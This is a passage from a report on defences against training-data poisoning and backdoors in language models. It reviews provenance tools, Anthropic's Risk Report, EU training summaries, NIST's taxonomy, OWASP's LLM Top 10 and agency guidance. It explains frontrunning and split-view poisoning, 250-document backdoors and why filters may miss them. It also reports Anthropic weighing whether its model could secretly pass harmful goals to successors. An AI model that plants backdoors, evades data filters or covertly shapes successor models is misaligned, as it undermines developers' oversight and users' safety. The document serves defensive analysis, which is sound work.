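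Croissant is a metadata format specifically for datasets, released in 2024 by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. A Croissant file describes a dataset's files, structure and licence in machine-readable form, and can include checksums. Its main purpose is to make datasets easier to find and load. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, generates Croissant files automatically for many of the datasets it hosts. This is good evidence of adoption, but the site can generate a file without anyone investigating where the data came from.

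The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its data provenance standards in 2024. The standards define fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses, and IBM tested them in its process for approving data. They are mainly for companies that buy or share datasets and need to know whether they may use them. They are less suited to billions of web pages with unknown authors.

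The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group for software security, released the first full version of its model-signing tool in 2025. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue that year. These signatures protect users from models altered after release, which is one kind of model poisoning. A signature is still valid, however, if the developer trained the model on poisoned data.

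Signing a model is much simpler than documenting its training data, because the developer only has to hash and sign the finished files. *LSRI* presents a prototype that covers saved versions of a model, and proposes adding signed records of datasets and their processing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes attaching a signed account of the data to the model's hash. Users would then know which data the developer claimed to have used, but they would still have to trust that claim or ask an auditor to check it.

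### What Anthropic says about poisoning controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, four months after the 250-document study, includes a brief but unusually direct description of how the company screens its training data for poison.

Anthropic runs "a limited set of automatic filters" over "much, but not all" of its training data, and staff regularly inspect samples by hand. The company expects these checks to catch most attempts to add extremely harmful data to fine-tuning, and attempts to add large amounts of suspicious data at any stage, but says they are not enough to rule out the risk. It removed some details from the published version to protect its intellectual property.

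Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 to write and edit training data, and its report considers the model itself as a potential attacker that could secretly give its successors harmful goals. The company rates its data checks as a moderate safeguard and relies more on having seen almost no sign that the model is inclined to do this.

The same filters might catch poisoned data from the web. But Anthropic says it expects to notice large amounts of suspicious pretraining data, so an attack with 250 documents could go undetected even if the checks work as the company describes.

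Research on emergent misalignment, not the research on web datasets, influenced this part of the report. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly more generally. Anthropic doubts that poisoned data too subtle to detect would cause severe harm this way, because it would have to compete with a large amount of ordinary training data.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic considered the risk that outside adversaries would plant backdoors in models that governments use. It had seen no successful example and thought success unlikely. But it said it knew too little about how governments use its models to test them realistically, so it could not be confident of finding such a backdoor.

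Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret, dividing the work so that no single team understands the whole pipeline, and planting known bad samples to check that nobody has weakened the filters. A company could publish how many of these samples its filters caught without revealing how the filters work. That number would be stronger evidence than a general description.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

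*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twenty concern training data, but none covers poisoning. Twelve of the 20 cover how the company acquired the data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover properties such as size and language.

The data indicator closest to poisoning covers the main purpose of each processing method. A developer that screens for poison could mention it there, but one that filters only for quality could earn the same credit by saying so. Another indicator covers how developers prevent theft of their finished models, a major security risk, but none covers tampering with the training data.

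Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic full credit for a broad description of how it acquired data for Claude 4. The company listed public web pages, private data from third parties, work by contractors, data from users who opted in, and data it generated internally. Readers can see from this list which routes an attacker might try, but they could not use it to trace a particular page or supplier.

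The overall scores are also a poor guide to security, because they measure how much a developer discloses, not how much poison its data contains. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Releasing a model's parameters does not guarantee openness about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 overall.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index started in October 2023, eight months after Carlini and colleagues' disclosure, but the stated reasons for creating it were corporate governance, preventing harm to society and promoting competition. It cannot show whether companies have improved their defences against poisoning.

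### Training-content summaries under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers public and private datasets, web crawling, user data and machine-written data, as well as how the developer respects copyright and removes illegal content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it also includes a summary of the top 10% of crawled domain names, measured by the amount of content taken from each.

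Copyright and other legal rights are the main reason for the requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The form has no question about poisoning.

The legal deadline appears to have had a strong effect. The duty to publish summaries of training content began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, although many major developers had released new models by then. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). A later count on its website, *GPAI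 Training Transparency*, reached 80, with summaries apparently missing for another 46 models. Some of the increase may come from better searching, because developers often put the summaries in hard-to-find places.

The summaries contain much less than a provenance record. The table compares the contents of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with what an investigator would need to trace a poisoned page.

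| Needed to trace a page | In OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|
| The exact public crawl | Common Crawl, with no version |
| The websites OpenAI's crawler visited | Types of website, with no domain names |
| When the crawler collected the page | Some time between about March 2013 and May 2026 |
| How OpenAI processed it | Examples such as quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering |
| Which models wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models |
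| Who supplied other data | Unnamed partners and vendors |

The list of models that generated the synthetic data is the most useful disclosure for security. If somebody found a backdoor in GPT-5.5, for example, outsiders would know that GPT-6 Astra might have learned from its output.

OpenAI also describes keyword rules, file hashes and classifiers for removing illegal content. Its "safety filtering" could include a search for poisoned data, but OpenAI does not define the term or mention poisoning in the summary. It entered "N/A" in the form's optional space for other information about data processing, where a developer could describe such a search.

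Other developers leave out similar information. The AI Accountability Lab found that most summaries named Common Crawl without a version and that none identified the websites a developer had crawled. The lab graded the summaries from A+ to F on transparency and on usefulness to people enforcing their rights. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's recent models received similar grades. Smaller open projects did better. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, received an A and an A+. The lab could not find summaries for some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of Anthropic's *Risk Report*.

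The lab did not grade the summaries for security, but some of the missing details would also be useful for security. Researchers have found the output of anti-AI tools in Common Crawl. If developers named the Common Crawl versions they used, outsiders could work out which models might have been trained on those pages, though not whether filtering had removed them. Naming every crawled site might help an attacker choose where to post, but naming a crawl version reveals much less because Common Crawl is already public.

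In its later count, the AI Accountability Lab cited press reports that the EU's AI Office was investigating whether developers had complied. Enforcement could produce more detailed summaries, but developers could answer every question fully without saying whether they check their data for poisoning.

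## How NIST classifies poisoning and what it recommends

The EU's form for describing training data has no question about poisoning. In the United States, NIST has published detailed, voluntary advice on the subject in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). Vassilev and colleagues wrote it mainly to provide a shared vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. It creates no legal standard and leaves organisations to decide how much risk to accept.

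The NIST report is based on published research, conversations with experts and its authors' own work. It reads like a literature survey with advice, and it has no checklist or test that a developer could pass or fail.

### The four kinds of poisoning

NIST's current edition, from March 2025, separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter that sorts emails, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. The part on predictive AI contains the main classification of poisoning, which groups attacks first by the attacker's aim.

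| Kind | The attacker's aim | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Make the model worse at everything | Training data | Spam emails full of words from ordinary mail, so that the filter starts blocking ordinary mail |
| Targeted poisoning | Change the output for a few chosen inputs | Training data | A few added examples with the wrong label |
| Backdoor poisoning | Change the output whenever a trigger appears | Training data and later inputs | A small patch on some training images, which have a false label |
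| Model poisoning | Any of these | The model's parameters | A compromised device that sends bad updates to a shared model |

Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by whether the attacker can change the labels as well as the examples. They call an attack clean-label poisoning if the attacker cannot change the labels. The image swap that Carlini and colleagues tested fits this description because the attacker could replace the pictures but not the captions.

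A backdoor attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and then include it in an input after the model is in use. Defenders therefore have a second chance to stop the attack by detecting the trigger in that input.

Most of the attacks on language models in earlier sections fit these categories. Poison Fountain's buggy code is availability poisoning, a bias towards Boeing over Airbus is targeted poisoning, and gibberish after a trigger phrase is a backdoor. But the part on generative AI does not clearly separate targeted poisoning from backdoors. Its examples of targeted poisoning include a model that gives useless answers when a query contains a trigger word, which would count as a backdoor in the part on predictive AI. The difference matters for testing because a tester can try a list of likely targets, such as well-known companies, but has little chance of guessing a secret phrase.

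### Defences for predictive models

Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice, because it lowers a model's scores on ordinary tests. Developers run those tests after training, so many defences are meant to clean the data beforehand. In one early method, RONI, the developer adds a training example, measures the model's accuracy, and drops the example if accuracy falls. Developers can also look for examples that differ from the rest, or train several models on different parts of the data and compare their predictions. Another option is to change the training itself, for example by combining the votes of several models.

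RONI would not work for pretraining. Even if each test took one second, checking the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix one at a time would take about 100 years. A single document among billions would also have no measurable effect on accuracy. Later methods need less computation, but any method that looks for a fall in accuracy will miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

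Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". They cite a proof that no defence can fully prevent one version, where the attacker targets a whole group of similar inputs. They suggest access controls, data cleaning and validation, and records of where data came from. They also mention differential privacy, which can make a model less accurate. These measures would make tampering inside a company harder, but would do less against a false claim on a public web page, because a record can correctly show where the page came from even when the page is poisoned.

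Researchers have proposed many more defences against backdoors. The main approaches are:

- **Cleaning the training data.** One method, activation clustering, runs the training examples through a model, records the model's internal activity and sorts the examples into groups. Poisoned examples may form a group of their own.
- **Reconstructing the trigger.** The defender searches for a small pattern that reliably makes the model misclassify its inputs. If one exists, it is probably a planted trigger.
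- **Inspecting the model.** The defender trains many clean and backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell them apart and applies it to the suspect model.
- **Tracing the source.** After somebody discovers an attack, a method called poison forensics works back to the training examples that caused it.

A developer who finds a backdoor can try to remove it by retraining or fine-tuning the model, or by deleting some of its internal connections. NIST also lists certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee.

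Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that most of these methods were built for image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a defender can search for a trigger for each label. A language model can produce any text, and its trigger could be any phrase anywhere in the prompt. Model inspection can also require thousands of extra models, which is impractical for large language models because training even one is expensive.

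Data cleaning works best when poison makes up a large share of the training data, which is a serious weakness against a backdoor planted with 250 documents. Cleaning methods have also failed on fairly small problems outside image recognition. In a study of malware detectors, for example, activation clustering and another cleaning method did not stop clean-label backdoors.

Vassilev and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. A model that learns to write formally after "Dear Sir", for instance, has linked a phrase to a behaviour, much as a backdoored model does. The same work describes a way to remove backdoors, but it assumes that the planted pattern is the strongest one in the data, which may not be true when an attacker uses a few hundred documents among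 billions.

Research on model poisoning has concentrated on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. The server can reject updates that look malicious, but a determined attacker can design updates that get through. A supplier who controls the training code is even harder to defend against, and NIST calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

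Published results may also make these defences look stronger than they are. Vassilev and colleagues warn that researchers test defences under different assumptions, so the results often cannot be compared. New defences can appear very effective until somebody tries an attack the designers did not expect. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it.

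### How practical NIST considers poisoning

The 2025 edition is not entirely consistent about how easy poisoning is. Vassilev and colleagues write in the section on predictive AI that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but in the section on generative AI they write that it may be practical and require only a small part of the dataset.

The NIST report describes three real incidents. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave, and the company took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. In another case, people submitted altered samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for identifying malicious files, until the service misclassified the family.

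All three systems kept learning from new inputs after release, so the attackers could see what worked and try again. Someone who poisons pretraining data may wait months for a new model to find out whether the attack worked, but they do not need access to the developer's systems, because the developer collects the poisoned page. The older incidents therefore show that people will attempt poisoning, but they are weak evidence of how often an attack on pretraining would succeed.

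### Poisoning as a supply-chain attack

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning and model poisoning under supply-chain attacks. AI developers depend on other people's data and models, just as software companies depend on code that others wrote. This classification suits generative AI because one organisation often trains a model that many others adapt, so a single backdoor could spread to all of their products.

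Section 3.2.3 contains the advice on defences. For web-scale datasets, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the provider publish cryptographic hashes and that anyone downloading the data check them. They accurately describe this as a basic integrity check against domain hijacking.

The recommendation covers only half of what Carlini and colleagues proposed. Section 3.2.3 does not mention Wikipedia, random snapshot order or a waiting period before release. A developer who followed the recommendation fully would still be exposed to frontrunning poisoning.

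Vassilev and colleagues discuss filtering in only one sentence. They say that developers can try to remove poisoned samples but that finding them in a large dataset "may be very difficult". They do not recommend a particular filter or say how much poison it should remove. Their caution was reasonable, since a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents can still leave enough for a backdoor. But later research supports more specific advice, such as removing comment sections when extracting text from web pages.

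The rest of section 3.2.3 covers finished models. Scanning a model's files can reveal ordinary software flaws but not a learned backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite proposals for finding backdoors by examining the model's internal workings or by detecting triggers while people use it. They also recommend treating the model as an untrusted part of a larger system and limiting the harm it could do. This is probably the most useful advice for a company that buys a model and cannot see its training data. For example, an assistant that needs approval to send emails cannot leak files by email on its own, even if a trigger activates a backdoor.

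In Section 4.2.1, Vassilev and colleagues explain why large datasets are hard to protect. Few developers publish key details of their data sources, and usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a model. They describe data repositories as lists of labels and links to files on other people's servers, which leaves much of the data outside any one company's security controls. They add that attackers could also use the free image-poisoning tools made to help artists protect their copyright.

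That description fits LAION-5B and similar image datasets, but not text datasets such as FineWeb and Dolma, which contain the text itself. NIST's most specific advice on web data therefore applies mainly to images. Its only advice on poisoned text, a harder problem, is the one sentence on filtering.

### How the advice changed between editions

NIST never finalized its 2019 draft and replaced it with a new one on 8 March 2023, just over two weeks after Carlini and colleagues released their study. Vassilev and colleagues accepted comments on the new draft until the end of September. NIST published the finished edition in January 2024 and the current one in March 2025.

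| Subject | March 2023 draft | January 2024 edition | March 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | A general warning about scraping | A warning that an attacker with little money can control part of a public dataset | The same warning |
| Domains | Not in the chapter on poisoning | An attacker can buy expired domains that supply a dataset | An attacker may be able to buy domains that supply a dataset |
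| Hashes | Not in the chapter on poisoning | Publish and check them, though this may not scale | Publish and check them |
| Cleaning data and models | Should be "widely used" | Should be "widely used" | Reduces the effects of some attacks |
| Generative AI | No separate part | A separate part, with a short passage on poisoning | More on fine-tuning data, inherited backdoors and checks on finished models |

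The disclosure almost certainly caused the additions on domains and hashes. In the March 2023 draft, Vassilev and colleagues listed nine works with Nicholas Carlini as first author, but not the web-scale study. By January 2024, they had described the study's attack and recommended its defence. Hyrum Anderson, one of the study's co-authors, had joined them in the meantime. He may have brought the material in, or somebody may have suggested it during the comment period.

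Vassilev and colleagues warned in the January 2024 edition that hashing might not work well for some large datasets spread across the internet. They referred readers to a later section for details, but that section describes the size of modern datasets without mentioning hashes. Storage is a minor obstacle, and the number of good images that the check discards is a more serious problem. The 2025 edition omits the warning and does not mention this problem, so a reader may think the check is easier to use than it is.

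NIST's list of options grew, but it now presents several of them less as recommendations than as possibilities. In January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that developers should protect cleaned datasets with provenance and integrity checks. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues say only that developers may do so, and add that it is unclear how well defences will work as attacks become more sophisticated.

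The additions on generative AI are more useful. The 2025 edition covers poisoned examples in instruction tuning and human feedback, triggers that switch off a model's safety training, and coding assistants poisoned to suggest insecure code. It also includes evidence that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning by another company. The 2023 draft emphasized classifiers and did not cover this research on language models.

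None of the editions reflects the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. In the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues reported that poisoning 0.001% of a web-scale dataset could cause targeted failures. In Olmo 3's final mix, that would be about 31,500 web documents, more than 100 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues later used to plant backdoors in the models they tested. The 2025 edition gives no figure and refers only to a relatively small portion of the dataset. Xander Davies of UK AISI co-wrote both that edition and the 250-document study, but the study came out about half a year later.

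NIST came closer to describing poisoning by the number of examples needed in its January 2024 press release. In it, Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the report, said that an attacker might need to control only a few dozen training samples. Oprea was speaking about AI systems in general. A few dozen is close to the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, but it would not have been enough in their pretraining experiments.

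Apostol Vassilev of NIST also said in the press release that the theoretical problems of securing AI remained unsolved, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was "selling snake oil". He was warning against promises of complete protection, and the report still recommends several partial defences.

### Corrections and signs of use

NIST has made only small corrections to the 2025 edition. According to the publication page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST uploaded a copy in April 2025 with updated author affiliations and better figure descriptions for blind readers, and in June it noted an error on the page where the index of attacks begins. NIST had said it intended to update the report as attacks and defences developed, but the publication page listed no later edition as of mid-November 2026.

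The current advice therefore predates the past year's main findings on poisoned documents, web comments and AI agents. It covers checking hashes but doesn't mention that adding clean data offers little protection against a backdoor.

NIST's website can link a publication to control families, the groups of security measures that organisations use to plan and audit their defences, but NIST has selected none for this report. A security team would have to work out for itself how to turn a category such as backdoor poisoning into a procedure that an auditor could check. NIST also helps to test the results of TrojAI, a research programme led by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. TrojAI develops methods for detecting backdoors but does not set rules for training data.

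The report's influence on developers is hard to trace, because they can adopt a measure without saying where they got the idea. In the best-documented change in practice, the dataset maintainer acted before NIST gave the advice. LAION, which credited Carlini and colleagues, computed its image hashes in the same month as the NIST draft that lacked the advice, ten months before the edition that included it. The report may still have helped to spread the practice, but showing that would require a developer to say which of the report's measures it applied, and to which data.

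## How OWASP and government security agencies treat poisoning

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks. Its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications is shorter than NIST's guide, and software teams can use it when they build products on somebody else's model. All three editions have an entry on poisoning. Government security agencies have also published advice, much of it for organisations that use AI systems without training them from scratch.

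### How OWASP makes the list

Volunteers write and rank the entries on OWASP's list. In the introduction to the first list, OWASP (2023) describes a team of nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors. The team spent a month proposing risks, wrote up 43 and voted in several rounds to choose ten. Smaller teams then revised each entry and invited public comments. The ranking therefore reflects practitioners' concerns rather than the frequency of attacks.

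The volunteers wrote mainly for people who design and build applications and plug-ins that use language models. Few of these readers will pretrain a model, so much of the advice on poisoning concerns fine-tuning data, suppliers and the behaviour of the finished model.

| | 2023 list | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2023 (version 1.1) | November 2024 | August 2026 |
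| Name of the entry | Training Data Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Rank | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| Basis of the ranking | Expert judgement | Expert judgement | Votes (75%) and incident records (25%) |

OWASP also covers poisoning in a separate entry on supply chains, which ranked fifth in 2023, third in 2025 and fourth in 2026. In the 2023 version, OWASP described an attacker who poisons a public dataset so that models fine-tuned on it favour certain companies. The poisoning entry's rank alone therefore understates how much attention OWASP gives the subject.

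### What changed between the 2023 and 2025 entries

OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM03*, covers data used for pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding (turning text into numbers that software can compare). The 2025 entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, also covers tampered models. It warns that a model from a public repository may contain a backdoor, or that its file may run harmful code when somebody opens it. Such code is ordinary malware, which can infect a computer even if the model's training data was clean.

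Both entries cover more than deliberate attacks. Their examples include users who accidentally put confidential information into training data, which is a privacy problem, and developers who train on unverified data. In 2023, OWASP explained that prompt injection could lead to poisoning if a developer trained on what users typed. The 2025 entry still mentions prompt injection as a way to insert misleading data but leaves out that explanation, so a reader could easily confuse the two attacks. It describes backdoors more clearly, however. OWASP warns there that a trigger could let an attacker get past a login check, steal data or run hidden commands, and that such behaviour is hard to find by testing.

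The 2023 disclosure by Carlini and colleagues clearly influenced OWASP. The 2023 entry uses their study's terms, split-view and frontrunning poisoning, and links to diagrams of both attacks. The diagrams come from the public code repository of Ads Dawson, who led work on the entries for that release. Both editions cite a talk that Nicholas Carlini gave at Stanford about the research.

However, neither OWASP entry includes the study's advice to check downloaded files against published hashes and to be careful about when a snapshot was taken. The 2025 entry also misdescribes the two attacks as exploiting "model training dynamics". They exploit how people distribute datasets, and they work before training begins. A reader who accepted that description might look for a defence in the training process and leave the download unchecked.

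Each entry cites eleven sources, and six appear in both. The five that OWASP dropped include Stanford course notes on training data and a paper on the security of federated learning. Three of the five new ones are about malicious or vulnerable model files and repositories. Another, Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, found that backdoors could persist through safety training. Many of the sources are blog posts and news articles, which suit busy developers but provide less evidence about which defences work.

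### Which recommendations a company can follow

OWASP listed seven groups of measures in 2023 and ten in 2025. The table separates some measures that OWASP combined. The last column is an inference from what each measure requires.

| Measure | 2023 | 2025 | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where data came from in a bill of materials | Yes | Yes, including changes to the data | Whoever collects the data |
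| Check that data and its sources are legitimate | Yes | Yes | Whoever collects the data |
| Vet suppliers of data | In the supply-chain entry | Yes | Any company that buys data |
| Use technical controls to keep out unintended sources | Yes | Yes | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model |
| Filter out unusual data | Yes | Yes | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model |
| Use separate fine-tuning data for each purpose | Yes | Yes | Whoever fine-tunes the model |
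| Track changes with data version control | No | Yes | Whoever stores the data |
| Monitor loss during training | Yes | Yes | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model |
| Test the model with simulated attacks | Yes | Yes | Anyone who can query the model |
| Look for suspicious outputs | Yes, with human review | Yes | Anyone who can query the model |
| Keep user information in a searchable database | No | Yes | The application's builder |
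| Base answers on retrieved documents | No | Yes | The application's builder |

An insurance company that fine-tunes a commercial model on 5,000 past replies to customers can check who wrote the replies, save each version of the dataset, and compare the new model's answers with those of the original. If an employee later alters 60 replies, version control will show which ones changed. This matters because 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

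The company can do almost nothing about the billions of documents used in pretraining. It cannot search them for a trigger phrase or check whether the developer removed comment sections. It can ask the developer about the data, test the model's behaviour and limit what the model can do. A bill of materials would help only if the developer supplied one with enough detail.

Even for data a company holds, version control detects only changes made after the first version was saved. If the company downloads poisoned images from an expired domain, its first saved version will already be poisoned. To detect the substitution, it would need the dataset maker's original hashes.

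Some of the other measures would do little against poisoning:

- **Monitoring loss.** Loss measures how badly a model predicts its training data. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions would barely change the average, though a large amount of gibberish might.
- **Federated learning.** OWASP mentions it in both editions as a way to limit the effect of bad data. But NIST warns that a compromised device can poison the shared model, so federated learning also gives attackers a new route.
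- **Retrieved documents.** OWASP recommends these in 2025 to reduce invented answers. They may correct a planted false claim, but they do not remove a backdoor, and an attacker could tamper with the documents too.

Moving user information from the training data to a searchable database lets the company delete false information without retraining the model. The database still needs protection, and OWASP has had a separate entry on weaknesses in this kind of storage since the 2025 edition.

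The 2025 entry also dropped one of OWASP's more useful suggestions from 2023, which was to use AutoPoison, a public tool for making poisoned training examples that promote a brand or teach a model to refuse requests. A developer could add such examples to a test dataset and count how many its filters caught. The newer entry recommends simulated attacks in general but names no tool for making poisoned examples.

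OWASP doesn't specify in either entry how much poison a measure should remove or how a company could show that it had followed the advice. Two companies could both report that they "use anomaly detection" even if one had caught 99% of planted test documents and the other had never tested its filter.

### The 2026 edition and its incident data

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a security training company, describes the poisoning entry as covering pretraining, fine-tuning, embeddings, retrieved documents, and systems that keep learning from new data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a vendor of security-testing software, the entry now also covers attacks that subvert fine-tuning.

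HackerDNA warns in its summary that behavioural tests give only weak assurance against backdoors, and that a company cannot patch a poisoned model as it would ordinary software. The company has to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it.

For the first time, the project used recorded incidents in its ranking. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that there had not been enough data to do this for earlier editions. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 contained enough detail.

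Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth place because "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third and pushed both supply-chain risks and poisoning down by one. This would have happened even if nobody had changed their view of poisoning, so the fall does not mean it has become less dangerous.

Incident records are also a poor measure of poisoning. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to block it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Poisoning, by contrast, may go unrecorded because the victim never notices it.

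The project leaders' main advice in 2026 is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage when someone does fool it. This suits a company that cannot inspect its model's training data, and it matches NIST's advice to treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system. However, limiting the model's access does not help when its answer causes the harm, such as a biased recommendation that a customer follows.

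The new edition may also be easier to fit into an existing security programme because, according to Invicti, an appendix links the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including two NIST publications on managing AI risks. The nine do not include NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which contains the agency's advice on dataset hashes. For teams that train models, OWASP's separate *Development-time threats* covers how to protect data and engineering systems while a model is being built.

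### What the NSA, CISA and their partners recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *AI Data Security* jointly with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Unlike OWASP's list, it is mainly for defence contractors, government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and other organisations that use AI in their daily work. It treats poisoned data as one of three main risks, alongside weaknesses in the data supply chain and gradual changes in the data a system receives.

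The agencies recommend ten general practices. Three bear most directly on tampering with training data:

- **Provenance.** Organisations should use trusted sources where possible and record the path of their data in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes.
- **Hashes.** They should use checksums and cryptographic hashes to confirm that data has not changed in storage or during transfer.
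- **Signatures.** They should sign the original data, and anyone who revises it should sign the new version.

Other practices, such as encryption, access controls and secure deletion, make it harder for an intruder or employee to alter or steal data that an organisation already holds. They do not protect against a web page that was already poisoned when the organisation collected it.

The agencies warn against assuming that web-scale datasets are clean. They recommend checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material "as much as possible" before using it, an important qualification for datasets of billions of documents. They also acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed records of who made or edited a file, cannot establish whether its content is true.

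The guidance covers both split-view and frontrunning poisoning. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, so CPO Magazine, a trade publication on data protection, overstates the evidence when it says malicious actors "have been seen using" these methods.

According to Periop Leader (2025), the agencies advise people who download such datasets to verify hashes of the raw data. This repeats the study's main recommendation, but it does not help against frontrunning poisoning.

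Developers of large web datasets routinely remove duplicates, mainly to make training more efficient. The agencies present the same step as part of data security, saying that data should be free of "unintentional duplicative or anomalous information". The guidance includes no test of whether a company has removed enough.

### Certificates and questions for suppliers

The agencies' most relevant advice for organisations that buy a finished model is to ask the developer for assurances. The agencies say developers should provide information about their data and sources, and certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. They also advise customers to be cautious about using a model without these assurances, and to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate.

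The word "known" makes such a certificate possible to sign but greatly weakens it, because a developer who never searched could sign the same statement as one who searched thoroughly and found nothing. The certificate would be more informative if it also stated how much of the data the developer screened, which kinds of poison the developer looked for, and how many planted test documents the search found.

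Anthropic, for example, acknowledges in its *Risk Report* that its checks cannot rule out poisoning. It could perhaps certify that it knew of no poisoned data, but not honestly that there was none.

More recent guidance also encourages customers to question their suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains in October 2025, a week after the 250-document study. It revised the advice in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand agency's page for the revised version, lists data among the components that organisations need to manage, along with models, software, hardware and outside services.

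According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the agencies want organisations to use the listed risks when writing questions and requirements for vendors. Before awarding a contract, a government department could, for instance, make a supplier explain how it checks fine-tuning data. A large customer can insist on answers that a small company would struggle to get.

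The Australian agency leaves each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise. It links the risks to NIST's taxonomy where it can. The agency is using NIST's vocabulary to organise its advice, as NIST intended, but this is not evidence that a developer has changed how it handles training data.

### The UK code, the ETSI standard and the EU AI Act

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, gives more guidance on pretraining. The government warns that public training data may be poisoned and that developers may discover this only after training, if at all. It asks them to record the data's source, including the address of each scraped page and when they collected it.

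ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and later developed it into a European standard. A standard gives buyers something specific to cite in a contract. But developers may keep the records private, so outsiders would need an audit or a supplier's statement to know whether the records exist.

The EU's AI Act goes further by creating a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to be secure against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components. The article does not prescribe a method or set a limit on how much poison may remain.

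The duty also falls mainly on the provider of the high-risk system, who may have built it on another company's model. A firm selling a hiring tool can protect its own fine-tuning data and test the tool for bias, but like the insurance company, it has difficulty checking the original model's pretraining data.

Under the Act's original schedule, this requirement would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027. Even without a delay, regulators would have had only four months to enforce the requirement by December 2026.

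### Evidence that organisations follow the advice

The available figures mostly measure interest. OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads of its new list in the first 48 hours and more than 30,000 project members on LinkedIn. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page for programmers, security teams use the list as a checklist when planning defences and simulated attacks. A team could do all of this without changing how it handles training data, perhaps because it concentrates on prompt injection or has no training data of its own.

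OWASP and the agencies recognise poisoning as a problem and have set out what organisations should do about it, but their documents do not show whether organisations have changed their practices. Better evidence would come from a survey of whether companies check dataset hashes, an audit of their provenance records, or a published contract that required poisoning tests. A certificate could also help if an independent assessor had examined the data and tested the filters.

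## Whether any defence works at pretraining scale

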